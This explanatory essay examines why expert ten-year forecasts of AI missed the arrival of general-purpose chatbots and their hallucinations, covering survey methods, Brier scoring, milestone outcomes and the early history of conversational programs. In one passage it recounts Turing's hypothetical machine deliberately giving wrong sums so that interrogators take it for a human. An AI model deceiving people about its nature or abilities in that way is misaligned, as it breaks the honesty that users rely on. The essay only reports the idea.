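# Why ten-year forecasts of AI fail: the case of chatbots and their hallucinations

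## What is being forecast, and what a chatbot is

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a prediction of what computer programs will be able to do. Governments and companies rely on such forecasts when they write rules or train workers. Those decisions often take about ten years to have their full effect, so ten-year forecasts are important, but they have a poor record.

The best-known miss concerns the chatbot, a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. In May and June 2016, a survey asked researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve by training on data, when computers would reach various milestones. It covered 32 milestones and received answers from 352 researchers, as Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Ten years later, one chatbot, ChatGPT, has more than 1 billion weekly users,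 according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), an announcement by its maker, OpenAI. The same program can write a history essay, computer code or a letter to the bank, but it sometimes invents its answers.

The 2016 questionnaire, published as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, covers many of the abilities of such a program. Researchers gave separate dates for answering factual questions using the internet, writing a school essay, writing simple Python code and doing the work of a telephone banking operator. No question concerned a single program that could do all of these. Beyond narrow tasks, the survey covered only "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and ChatGPT falls well between the two. The survey also had no question about a program that writes fluently and makes things up. The survey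 team wrote its questions after interviewing machine-learning researchers, so the omission suggests that the idea was not prominent in the field. It does not prove that nobody had the idea, because respondents had little room to raise subjects of their own.

### Five ways a forecast can miss

A forecast about AI can be wrong about whether an ability arrives, when it arrives, what form it takes, what faults come with it, and how widely people use it. Being right about one of these is little evidence of being right about the others.

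A capability is something an AI system can do to a stated standard, whether or not anyone uses it for that, and small changes in wording can change that standard a lot. The 2016 essay milestone, for example, required a history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, and it would have been easier without the second condition. According to AI Impacts, the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could, if it chose, build the system in less than a year. An ability can meet that definition without anyone ever seeing it, which makes some of the forecasts hard to check.

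If an ability arrives earlier than forecast, people are unprepared for it, and if it is late, they have paid for preparations they cannot use until it arrives.

The form that AI will take is easier to overlook. A reader of the 2016 list could reasonably picture 32 separate programs, each built for its own task. A school that expects an essay-writing program can plan to ban it, but if the same program also tutors pupils in algebra and helps their teachers with timetables, the ban would take away that help too.

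A milestone describes success and leaves out how a program fails. One item in the survey required a program to answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert with internet access. A program could meet that standard on average and still fabricate one answer in fifty, and under the milestone it would count the same as a program that left the fiftieth question blank.

Whether people use a capability is a separate question from whether it exists, and the survey excluded use with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates the first existence of a capability from its deployment in products, and both from its effects on society. The delays between these stages vary widely. American factories adopted electricity two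 to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, later hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but took seven months longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

### How forecasters state and score their forecasts

Forecasters usually give a date, a probability or an interval. The 2016 survey used two versions of its questions about milestones. Some respondents estimated the number of years until the chance of success reached 10%, 50% and 90%; others estimated the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on a curve of probability over time, and a consistent person would produce the same curve either way. But respondents who gave years expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than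 those who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues knew of no good reason to prefer either version, so they averaged the two.

To combine the group's answers, they fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The median forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. For the school essay, that was 2026, 9.6 years ahead. The years in which the average curve reaches 25% and 75% bound a 50% interval. If these intervals are sound, about half of all milestones should be reached within them.

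A median of 2026 means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before then as to happen later or never, not that they expect it in 2026. One early arrival therefore proves little, and a fair test needs many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

The usual rule comes from the weather service. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed to square the gap between the stated probability and what happened, and to average the squares. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over *n* forecasts,

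Brier score = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*p* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier also counted the error for the "no" side, so his scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.) Suppose a forecaster gives three milestones chances of 80%, 30% and 50% of arriving within ten years, and the first two arrive but the third does not. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.49 and 0.25, and their average, the score, is 0.26. Someone with no opinion who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better.

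Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest, and so best, when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.30 if they state 100%. Brier illustrated the rule with ten actual forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said "30%" each time would have scored 0.42.

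Calibration is a narrower test of how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 20 milestones a 70% chance, about 14 should be reached. The forecaster was too cautious if 19 are reached and too confident if only 8 are. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little help, as the repeated "30%" shows, so the Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones.

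Both measures have too little data when applied to ten-year forecasts of AI. A ten-year forecast yields one result per decade, while a weather forecaster gets one every day. The results also aren't independent, since one advance in training methods can make many milestones achievable at once. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the main weaknesses of the field. Forecasts can also be scored only on questions that somebody asked, a limit that more data would not remove. The 2016 survey lets us grade researchers' forecasts of whether and when AI would write a school essay, but it had no questions about the form of the chatbot or its tendency to make things up.

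### Where the forecasts come from

Surveys of researchers collect the views of people close to the work. The 2016 survey, led by Katja Grace, invited 1,634 authors from two leading conferences, and 21% replied. People close to the work don't necessarily predict its future well. Grace and her colleagues cite a long-running study in which political experts predicted events less well than crude statistical extrapolation did. According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Grace regards such guesses as only weak evidence.

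Forecasting tournaments and public platforms pool many people's answers and keep score. Some entrants are superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about world affairs. Sarma and colleagues find that crowd forecasts have a good record on short-range, well-specified questions, but doubt that this record carries over to distant and unprecedented ones. Forecasts on the platform Metaculus give some reason for this doubt. In 2020 the median forecast there for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most paid work as well as people can, was about 2070. By early 2026 it was about 2033. At least one of those dates must be badly off, and the platform's definition is easier to meet than those many experts use.

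Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future. For example, the research group METR measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Extrapolation assumes that the trend will continue, and it forecasts only the measured quantity, which may not be the one that matters.

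A written scenario is a story of how events might unfold. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a path from the AI systems of the time to AI that automates AI research. People can use a scenario without agreeing on how likely it is. Defence planners, for example, prepare for contingencies whose likelihood they dispute. The same approach suits deep uncertainty, where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even which outcomes are possible.

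### From predicting text to answering questions

Chatbots are much older than ChatGPT. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, which picked out key words and followed set rules to turn a user's statements into questions, according to a Computer History Museum exhibit. Today's chatbots instead use a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text. The museum compares it to a phone's word suggestions, but on a far bigger scale.

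Training begins with a neural network, which uses a huge set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. At first the weights are random. Engineers feed in a stretch of text, cut into words and parts of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. It repeats this across more than a trillion words, by the museum's figure, many of them from the web. Nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025).

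This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. It will extend the opening of a recipe, and it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, since web pages contain both. A second stage of training turns the base model into an assistant. People write examples of good replies and correct or rank the model's own attempts, and engineers adjust the weights again to make the preferred kinds of reply more probable. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, is one such assistant.

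When a user types a question, the program computes a probability for each possible next piece of the reply, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Many chatbots can also search the web while replying, but without a search, the program does not look the answer up at any step.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is false content in a language model's output that is worded as fact. In 2025 a lawyer in Cleveland filed a brief she had drafted with AI in a lawsuit against the city, and four of the court decisions she cited do not exist. When the federal court demanded copies, she sent 1,395 pages of other case law, and at a hearing she offered three different cases before acknowledging that she could not find the four. The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely in November 2026 for this and other misconduct, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended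 for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

The lawyer was the dishonest one in this story. A lie requires a speaker who believes one thing and says another in order to deceive, and a program can produce a false citation without any such belief or purpose. Inventing a case also differs from making an ordinary mistake about a real one. The court found that the brief also misrepresented the significance of seven other cases. A reader can open those decisions and see where the brief went wrong, but can't do this with the four decisions that were invented.

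Asking the same question several times often helps to tell a hallucination from a misremembered fact. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a researcher's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong, whereas a person who misremembers a title tends to give the same wrong title again. In practice the distinction is loose, and on one test of short factual questions OpenAI counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, whatever its cause.

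Some early users did not expect chatbots to hallucinate. In 2023 a federal court in New York penalised lawyers over six fake opinions bearing the names of real judges, as Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) records. One of the lawyers said he had assumed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own", according to the law firm Proskauer.

### What models can do at the end of 2026

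The newest models do much more than converse. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions, that specialists in many disciplines wrote to be very hard. An early model scored roughly 8%, and by the start of 2026 the best score that Sarma and colleagues list had reached 37%. Models also work as agents, which carry out long series of steps with little supervision. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could complete software tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. If that length doubled every seven months, it would reach about sixteen hours after a year, and agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models still make things up, and this has been harder to fix than their lack of ability. Sarma and colleagues had three leading models of late 2025 draft much of their review, and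 when they checked the drafts they found references to papers that did not exist.

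## What AI researchers predicted in 2016 and 2022

Grace's 2016 survey had 352 respondents, but her team gave each person a random selection of the questions to keep the questionnaire to about 12 minutes, so only 24 to 52 people considered each milestone. The date for the school essay comes from 42 researchers and the date for proving publishable theorems from 31. On the questionnaire's opening page, which AI Impacts has published, the team warned of "substantial uncertainties" and asked for "current best guesses".

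Grace and colleagues reported that the panel gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

### Twelve milestones, ten years on

Scoring the forecasts means deciding when AI first reached each milestone. The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander graded the whole list in June 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and called the job "hard and subjective". The table uses his outcomes except for the two in mathematics, which draw on *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), a later review of forecasts by the writer Benjamin Todd. The forecast dates are the median numbers of years in Grace and colleagues' paper, added to 2016 and rounded.

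| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | When AI reached it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by June 2023 | At least 4 years late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 1 year early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by June 2023 | At least 1 year late |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 2022 | Not by June 2023 | At least 1 year late |
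| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2022 | 1 year early |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years early |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| Give good answers where no definite answer exists | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years early |
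| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | By 2026 | About 24 years early |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 | By 2026 | About 33 years early |

Of the twelve milestones whose timing is reasonably clear, nine came early and three came late. The timing of the other twenty is less clear, so this count is a poor guide to them. The three late milestones, two involving video games and one a robot task, were overdue by June 2023, so they count as late even if they have been reached since. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 forecasts generally showed the same split, with progress slower than the panel expected in games and robotics and faster in language, including programming.

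By far the largest errors were in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. By then models had also scored 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems with known answers. Today's models can therefore almost certainly match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate contest that also sets hard problems with known answers.

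The theorem milestone is less clear-cut, because its wording requires AI to think up the theorems as well as prove them. Solving problems that mathematicians posed does not show that AI can think up its own. But even if AI took another ten years to reach the milestone, it would do so more than twenty years ahead of the forecast.

Published accounts differ on how accurate the panel's forecast for the school essay was. Alexander gives the median as 2023 and calls it "exactly right", whereas the paper's abstract gives 2026. Both figures come from the same survey, but the paper combines respondents who named years with respondents who gave probabilities. Alexander does not explain his method, but his dates appear to be the medians for only the people who named years. For the task of sorting unfamiliar images into classes, he reports that people who named years answered 2020, while people who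 gave probabilities put the chance by 2026 at 50%. His table lists 2020.5 for this task. AI Impacts had published medians of this kind separately in *2016 ESPAI Narrow AI task forecast timeline* (2017). People who name years tend to expect things sooner, so leaving out the other respondents would produce an earlier forecast for the essay.

The paper's averaging can also make a predicted date later. Suppose three people put the chance of an AI-written essay by 2023 at 70%, 50% and 5%. The middle person's forecast reaches 50% in 2023, but the average chance for that year is only 42%, so the average curve reaches 50% later.

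Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. The 2016 question about writing a bestselling novel has produced at least three medians: 2046 in Alexander's table, 2049 in the original paper and 2059 in Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The choice of method also determines whether the panel's forecast for the essay was exactly right or three years too late, and whether AI answered simple factual questions a year later or a year earlier than predicted.

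### The same questions in 2022

Grace's team repeated the survey between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). About 740 researchers took part, 17% of those invited, and 45 of them had also answered in 2016.

This panel did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by June 2023, all earlier than the panel's median forecast. Eight fell outside the panel's 90% interval, meaning the researchers had given each less than a 10% chance of coming so soon.

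AI had reached some of the nine milestones before the 2022 survey began. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series champion, yet the 2022 panel expected this milestone in 2027. The panel expected AI to write simple Python code and sort unfamiliar images in 2025, but Alexander dates both to 2021. Grace had kept these questions so that the two surveys would match.

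The respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so interpreted the questions as asking for something harder. Alexander tests this explanation on five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The explanation does not apply to these, because they had not been reached when the panel answered, yet the panel expected them to take between four and ten years.

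The score of nine early and none late overstates the failure. The earliest median the panel gave for any milestone was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023, and any that AI had reached had to count as early. Five of the nine also arrived with a single product, so they are closer to one surprise than five. The intervals are better evidence of the failure. If each of the 32 milestones had less than a 10% chance of coming so soon, about three at most should have done so, but eight did.

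The researchers were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected order and the actual one at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Both panels expected Angry Birds to be the first milestone AI reached, but AI had still not reached it in June 2023.

### Two wordings, 77 years apart

Experts predicted the timing of progress in their own field badly, partly because many of them had no settled opinion when surveyed. People without settled opinions are prone to framing effects, meaning that their answers change with the wording of a question even when its substance stays the same.

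The biggest framing effect in these surveys came from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Grace's team asked most of the 2016 respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answer was 2061. They asked the rest the same question about every *occupation*, and the answer was 2138. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

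The panel's answers about individual jobs are inconsistent in the same way. Respondents who had studied in Europe as undergraduates estimated that AI research would be automated in 80 years, while those who had studied in North America estimated 124 years. Yet the panel as a whole gave machines an even chance of doing every task, including AI research, within 45 years.

The gap reappeared each time the survey was repeated. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the two dates were 2060 and 2164 in 2022, and 2047 and 2116 in 2023. They do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request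 to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed the date back. Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing their workers, although the instructions told them to consider only whether it was feasible. Part of the gap may therefore come from people understanding the two questions differently, but it's hard to see how that could account for 70 years.

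Forecasts also vary a good deal depending on whether a survey asks for years or probabilities. In the 2023 survey, people who named years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities implied 34 years.

Alexander thinks that many respondents made up an opinion on the spot. He compares them to the public in a 2010 poll, in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than supported letting "homosexuals" do so. A change of wording can change the answer of someone who has no firm view. The 2016 panel's replies support this explanation. Only 8% said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would outdo people at everything, and a third had thought about it a little or very little. Many of them worked on narrow technical problems and had no particular reason to consider it.

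Predictions also varied widely with where respondents had studied. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, against 74 years for those from North America. Seniority and number of citations, both possible signs of expertise, did not predict the answers. The regional gap nearly disappeared for truck driving, which the two groups put 10.2 and 10.6 years away, but it was 64 years for the automation of all occupations. Respondents could judge truck driving from the self-driving vehicles that companies were already testing on public roads in 2016, but they had nothing as concrete for the automation of all human work.

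### The rolling horizon

Respondents without a settled opinion still have to give a number. Alexander suggests that they often pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, and that the same numbers sound reasonable in any year. He cites Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts put transformative AI about 30 years away no matter when people make them. Thirty years is soon enough to interest an audience, but far enough off that nobody will ask which current research will lead to it and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

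*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) fits the law well. Its respondents gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040 to 2050, roughly 30 years after a short version of the paper appeared in 2014. The forecasts of Grace's 2016 panel fit less well, at 45 years on one wording of the question and 122 on the other. However, Grace asked about machines that were better than humans at everything, which is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's definition of machines that could do most professions as well as a typical human.

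A weaker form of the law is the rolling horizon, in which the predicted date gets later as time passes. Alexander measured it by comparing the dates predicted for each milestone in 2016 and 2022. The shift would be zero if researchers had a fixed date in mind, and six years if they said each milestone was the same number of years away both times. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two. The average shift was only about one year, because three dates moved much earlier, by 29 years for publishable theorems, 24 for the Putnam and 14 for the bestselling novel.

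If researchers always predict that moderately hard tasks are six years away, one survey can look accurate and the next inaccurate, even though their way of forecasting hasn't changed. Suppose AI masters one of these tasks in 2023. The forecast made in 2016 would be 2022, one year too early, and the forecast made in 2022 would be 2028, five years too late.

Forecasters can have good reason to move a date back. Someone who gives a breakthrough a 10% chance each year should expect even odds of seeing it within six to seven years. If six years pass without it and they still give it a 10% chance each year, their estimate should again be six to seven years. Some delay was therefore correct for milestones that AI had not reached by 2022, such as folding laundry. This reasoning does not justify a forecast of 2027 for poker, which AI had mastered in 2019. It also fits language tasks less well, because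 language models improved quickly between the surveys, giving researchers reason to raise the yearly chance for those tasks.

The evidence is also weaker for human-level AI than for the narrower milestones. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for machines doing every task came forward by a year, from 2061 to 2060. The two panels were mostly different people, so comparing them cannot show how individuals changed their forecasts. Zhang and colleagues came closer to a direct test in 2019, when they surveyed 2016 respondents again and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. The group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, a shift of 14 years in little more than three. That is more than a rolling horizon would produce, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

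### After ChatGPT

Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT. The predicted date for machines doing every task moved up from 2060 to 2047. The team had widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, but found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

The dates for particular tasks changed much less. Across the 32 milestones from the earlier surveys, the average date became one year earlier, and 11 of the dates became later. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general sense of how fast AI was moving more than their view of what would happen next. The team again kept every old milestone, so some of these dates are for things AI had already done.

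The 2023 panel expected AI to produce publishable mathematical theorems in 22 years, or about 2045, and to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. Grace's team asked again in December 2024 and received responses from 1,580 researchers, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that their median for solving such a problem was about 2054. The forecast may have slipped by four years in one year, or the two figures may have been averaged differently.

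OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after that survey. The researchers had expected it to take about thirty years, which is a very large error even for a ten-year forecast, and they answered two years after ChatGPT had shown how quickly AI could change. Todd was also surprised, because he had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, which models were already learning to do, and having new insights. Many of the researchers may have made the same assumption.

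Some experts came closer. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey described by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. If the Navier–Stokes solution counts, the 81% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.04 and the 30% forecast earns 0.49. A median alone would have hidden this sharp disagreement, which anyone planning around AI in mathematics needed to know about.

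### Was the 2016 panel accurate or lucky?

The best case for the 2016 panel is *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, which gives the researchers a Brier score of 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% to everything. If they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, the score would have been 0.26, and if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor, it would have been 0.29. Their forecasts implied that about nine milestones would be reached by the time of the analysis, and ten were. Alexander likewise found that six milestones came before the panel's date and six after, with only Angry Birds outside the 90% interval. He doubts that most journalists or technology executives would have come as close.

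The panel got the overall pace about right, but the researchers' views about particular tasks, where their expertise should have helped most, added almost nothing. Suppose someone had taken only the panel's total, nine out of 32, and given every milestone the same 28% chance. If the analysis covers all 32 milestones, that person would have scored 0.22, almost exactly the same as the panel.

The balance between early and late milestones is less impressive for the same reason. It came largely from two opposite errors, as language milestones arrived earlier than the panel predicted and games and robotics milestones arrived later. It also depends on some doubtful grading. Alexander's table for the 2016 panel counts making a video from a new angle and transcribing accented speech as reached, but his table for the 2022 panel lists both as still open. Without them, the number of early milestones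 falls from six to four.

Both scorings were also done too early to show the errors in the mathematics forecasts. A forecast of 2050 for the Putnam could not yet be counted as wrong in 2023, but by 2026 it was one of the worst on the list.

In 2022, Grace's team asked similar researchers the same questions as in 2016. The new panel had six more years of evidence, but its forecasts were much less accurate. If the 2016 panel had succeeded because it had a sound way of judging progress, the 2022 panel should have been able to do the same. Luck better explains most of the 2016 panel's success, especially the school essay forecast, which Alexander reports was exactly right.

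The panel had some idea of what was coming. Even the 2022 forecasts matched the true order slightly better than chance, and in 2016 it took some insight to expect so many milestones within ten years. But the 2016 panel predicted that AI would fold laundry four years before it could write a school essay. Anyone who used those dates to decide whose work would change first would have prepared clothing shop staff before professional writers.

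## Why few people expected fluent chatbots that invent facts

The researchers in Grace's surveys expected AI to answer simple factual questions first and open-ended ones years later. The chatbot that arrived could answer both kinds, but it was weaker on facts. The expectation that facts would come first was much older than the surveys. For most of AI's history, people who worked on talking machines assumed a machine would have to know about the world before it could talk about it.

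### Talking machines, 1950 to 2016

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes.

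Turing's prediction took more than fifty years to come true. In 2024 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported results from a simplified version of the game, with one conversation partner at a time, in which people took the language model GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. They took ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, for a human 22% of the time. Turing's prediction required 30%, so a program with no knowledge of the world could come close to his standard.

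One of Turing's sample exchanges contains a false answer. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the machine pauses for half a minute, then gives a total that is 100 too low. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine playing the game could work out the right answer but would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect sums would reveal that it was a machine.

ELIZA made few factual errors because it stated almost no facts. According to the Computer History Museum, users read emotion and meaning into its replies even when they knew the program understood nothing. This alarmed ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum.

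Researchers who wanted a machine to say true things put the knowledge in by hand. Around 1970 Terry Winograd at MIT built SHRDLU, a program that could discuss a simulated table of blocks because it held a complete record of the blocks. In 1984 Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical statements, for example that people stop buying things once they die. Lenat planned to have his staff enter facts until the program could understand ordinary text and learn by reading it. They entered millions of statements over nearly four decades, but Cyc never reached the point where it could understand text in general.

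In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls that as a journalist in 1983 he assumed, like most people in AI, that someone would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine. He was interviewing Geoffrey Hinton, who favoured neural networks, but he doubts that even Hinton fully understood the alternative then. By 2018 Hinton was telling an audience that a system works much better if people put no linguistic knowledge into it and let it acquire its own.

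People who used or watched AI programs before 2016 had seen them dodge a question, signal doubt or give up, but had little reason to expect a confident, detailed answer that was false. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, attributes the win largely to an efficient way of organising and retrieving information. Watson also estimated its confidence in each answer and did not buzz in when the estimate was low. In a final round, where the rules required a response, it answered a clue about US cities with "Toronto" followed by five question marks. Siri, which Apple built into the iPhone the same year, matched spoken requests to tasks such as setting an alarm, and often fell back on a web search when it found no match.

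### The messaging bots of 2016

In the spring of 2016 several technology companies bet that conversation would replace apps. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promoted bots as the next big way of using computers, and in April Facebook invited businesses to build bots for its Messenger service that could take flower orders or deliver the news. Most of these bots recognised only a short list of requests and answered anything else with an error message or an irrelevant reply. Early in 2017 the news site The Information reported that bots on Messenger were failing on about 70% of requests unless a person stepped in.

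Microsoft had also tried a chatbot, Tay, that used previous conversations to shape its replies. After 16 hours on Twitter, Tay was repeating hateful language that users had fed it, according to the Computer History Museum, and Microsoft took it down.

Grace's team sent out its first survey within weeks of these events. The respondents had just seen that scripted bots were useless outside their scripts and that a bot that learned from the public could turn abusive. Neither experience gave them reason to think a bot that learned from data would soon be useful, or that its main fault would be making things up.

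### Stanford's picture of 2030

Stanford University published the first report of its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence in September 2016. A panel of seventeen, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, described how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. The report covered eight areas, including transport, healthcare and education, and mentioned conversation only as a feature of other products.

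Much of what the Stanford panel wrote about conversation was right. It reported that research was moving towards systems able to "interact with people through dialog, not just react to stylized requests". It saw an opportunity to build real assistants for doctors by supporting "free-form dialogue". It also expected people's conversations with robots and entertainment systems to be limited at first and then become more human-like.

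The panel did not expect a single program to do all of this. It found no "general purpose" AI in the approaches it considered, and wrote that each application needed years of research and "a careful, unique construction". That was a fair description of 2016, but the panel assumed it would remain true and expected growth in "similarly targeted applications". Its chapter on education covers software for grading essays and writing test questions, but not for writing students' essays. On law, the panel asked who would have to pass the bar exam if a program gave legal advice, but did not consider that the program might cite cases that do not exist.

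The panel did expect AI to make mistakes, and warned that users could lose trust in AI because of them. Its example was an accident involving a self-driving car. Everyone at the scene of a crash knows it has happened, but a reader has to look up a false citation to discover that it is wrong. The panel also wrote that self-driving cars would "soon be commonplace" and would strongly influence what the public thought of AI, as chatbots have since done.

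The panel wrote that life-changing AI products do not appear "as a bolt from the blue" and that new techniques would arrive gradually, though small improvements in technique, computing power or data could occasionally produce "novel, game-changing applications". ChatGPT fits this exception, since it was a modest change to an existing model. The panel also expected some older methods to return as researchers ran into the "inevitable limitations" of deep learning, which trains large neural networks directly on data, but the breakthrough in conversation came from making those networks much larger.

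The panel gave almost no dates or probabilities and looked ahead to 2030, so its report cannot be scored like a survey. The report is better evidence of what seventeen well-informed people thought worth discussing in 2016, which did not include AI systems inventing facts.

### Facts first, conversation later

The forecasts in the 2016 survey reflect the same assumption. According to Alexander's figures, the panel expected AI to give good answers to simple factual questions in 2021 and to open-ended ones in 2026, but AI reached both milestones in 2022.

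The summer 2022 panel still made this assumption. It expected AI to answer simple factual questions in 2026 or 2027 and open-ended ones in 2027, and to give good answers to questions with no definite answer in 2032. By Alexander's grading, ChatGPT met all three milestones at once a few months later.

A program trained to continue text plausibly can answer whether France should have a king by writing well, because the question has many good answers. Only one answer is right if the question is when a minor French minister was born, and a wrong date reads just as smoothly. People learn simple facts first, and a child can name the capital of France years before being able to discuss whether the country should have a king. This makes it seem sensible to expect programs to develop in the same order.

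Telephone banking supports this explanation. In Alexander's figures, the 2016 panel expected AI to handle it as well as a human operator by 2022 and to write the school essay by 2023. In June 2023, he judged that AI could write the essay but not yet do the banking. Bank customers need the correct balance every time, while an essay can earn a high grade even if it contains a doubtful sentence.

### Early signs of hallucination

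Some researchers had noticed the problem before any of these forecasts. In May 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published a blog post about small neural networks he had trained to predict text one character at a time. One network, trained on Wikipedia, produced imitation articles with formatting and links. Karpathy wrote that one of the web addresses did not exist and that the model "just hallucinated it". He saw this as a sign of how much the network had picked up, since nobody had taught it what a web address looks like.

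The following month Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google released *A Neural Conversational Model*, a paper about a network they had trained on film subtitles. The network could hold a simple conversation without any hand-written rules. It also answered that a spider has three legs, and it gave its job as lawyer and then, when they reworded the question, as doctor. Vinyals and Le considered its lack of a consistent personality a serious drawback. So a program that could converse but got basic facts wrong existed a year before Grace's survey. Its replies were so short and simple that few people would have thought of relying on it.

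Translation gave stronger evidence because companies were already using neural networks for it. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles tested systems on kinds of text absent from their training data. A system trained on translations of the Koran turned the German for "Look around you" into "Take heed of your own souls," which is good English but has almost nothing to do with the original. Older translation systems tended to produce broken sentences when they failed, which at least warned the reader. In 2018 Katherine Lee and colleagues at Google showed that adding a single word to a sentence could make a system produce an unrelated translation, and they called these outputs hallucinations.

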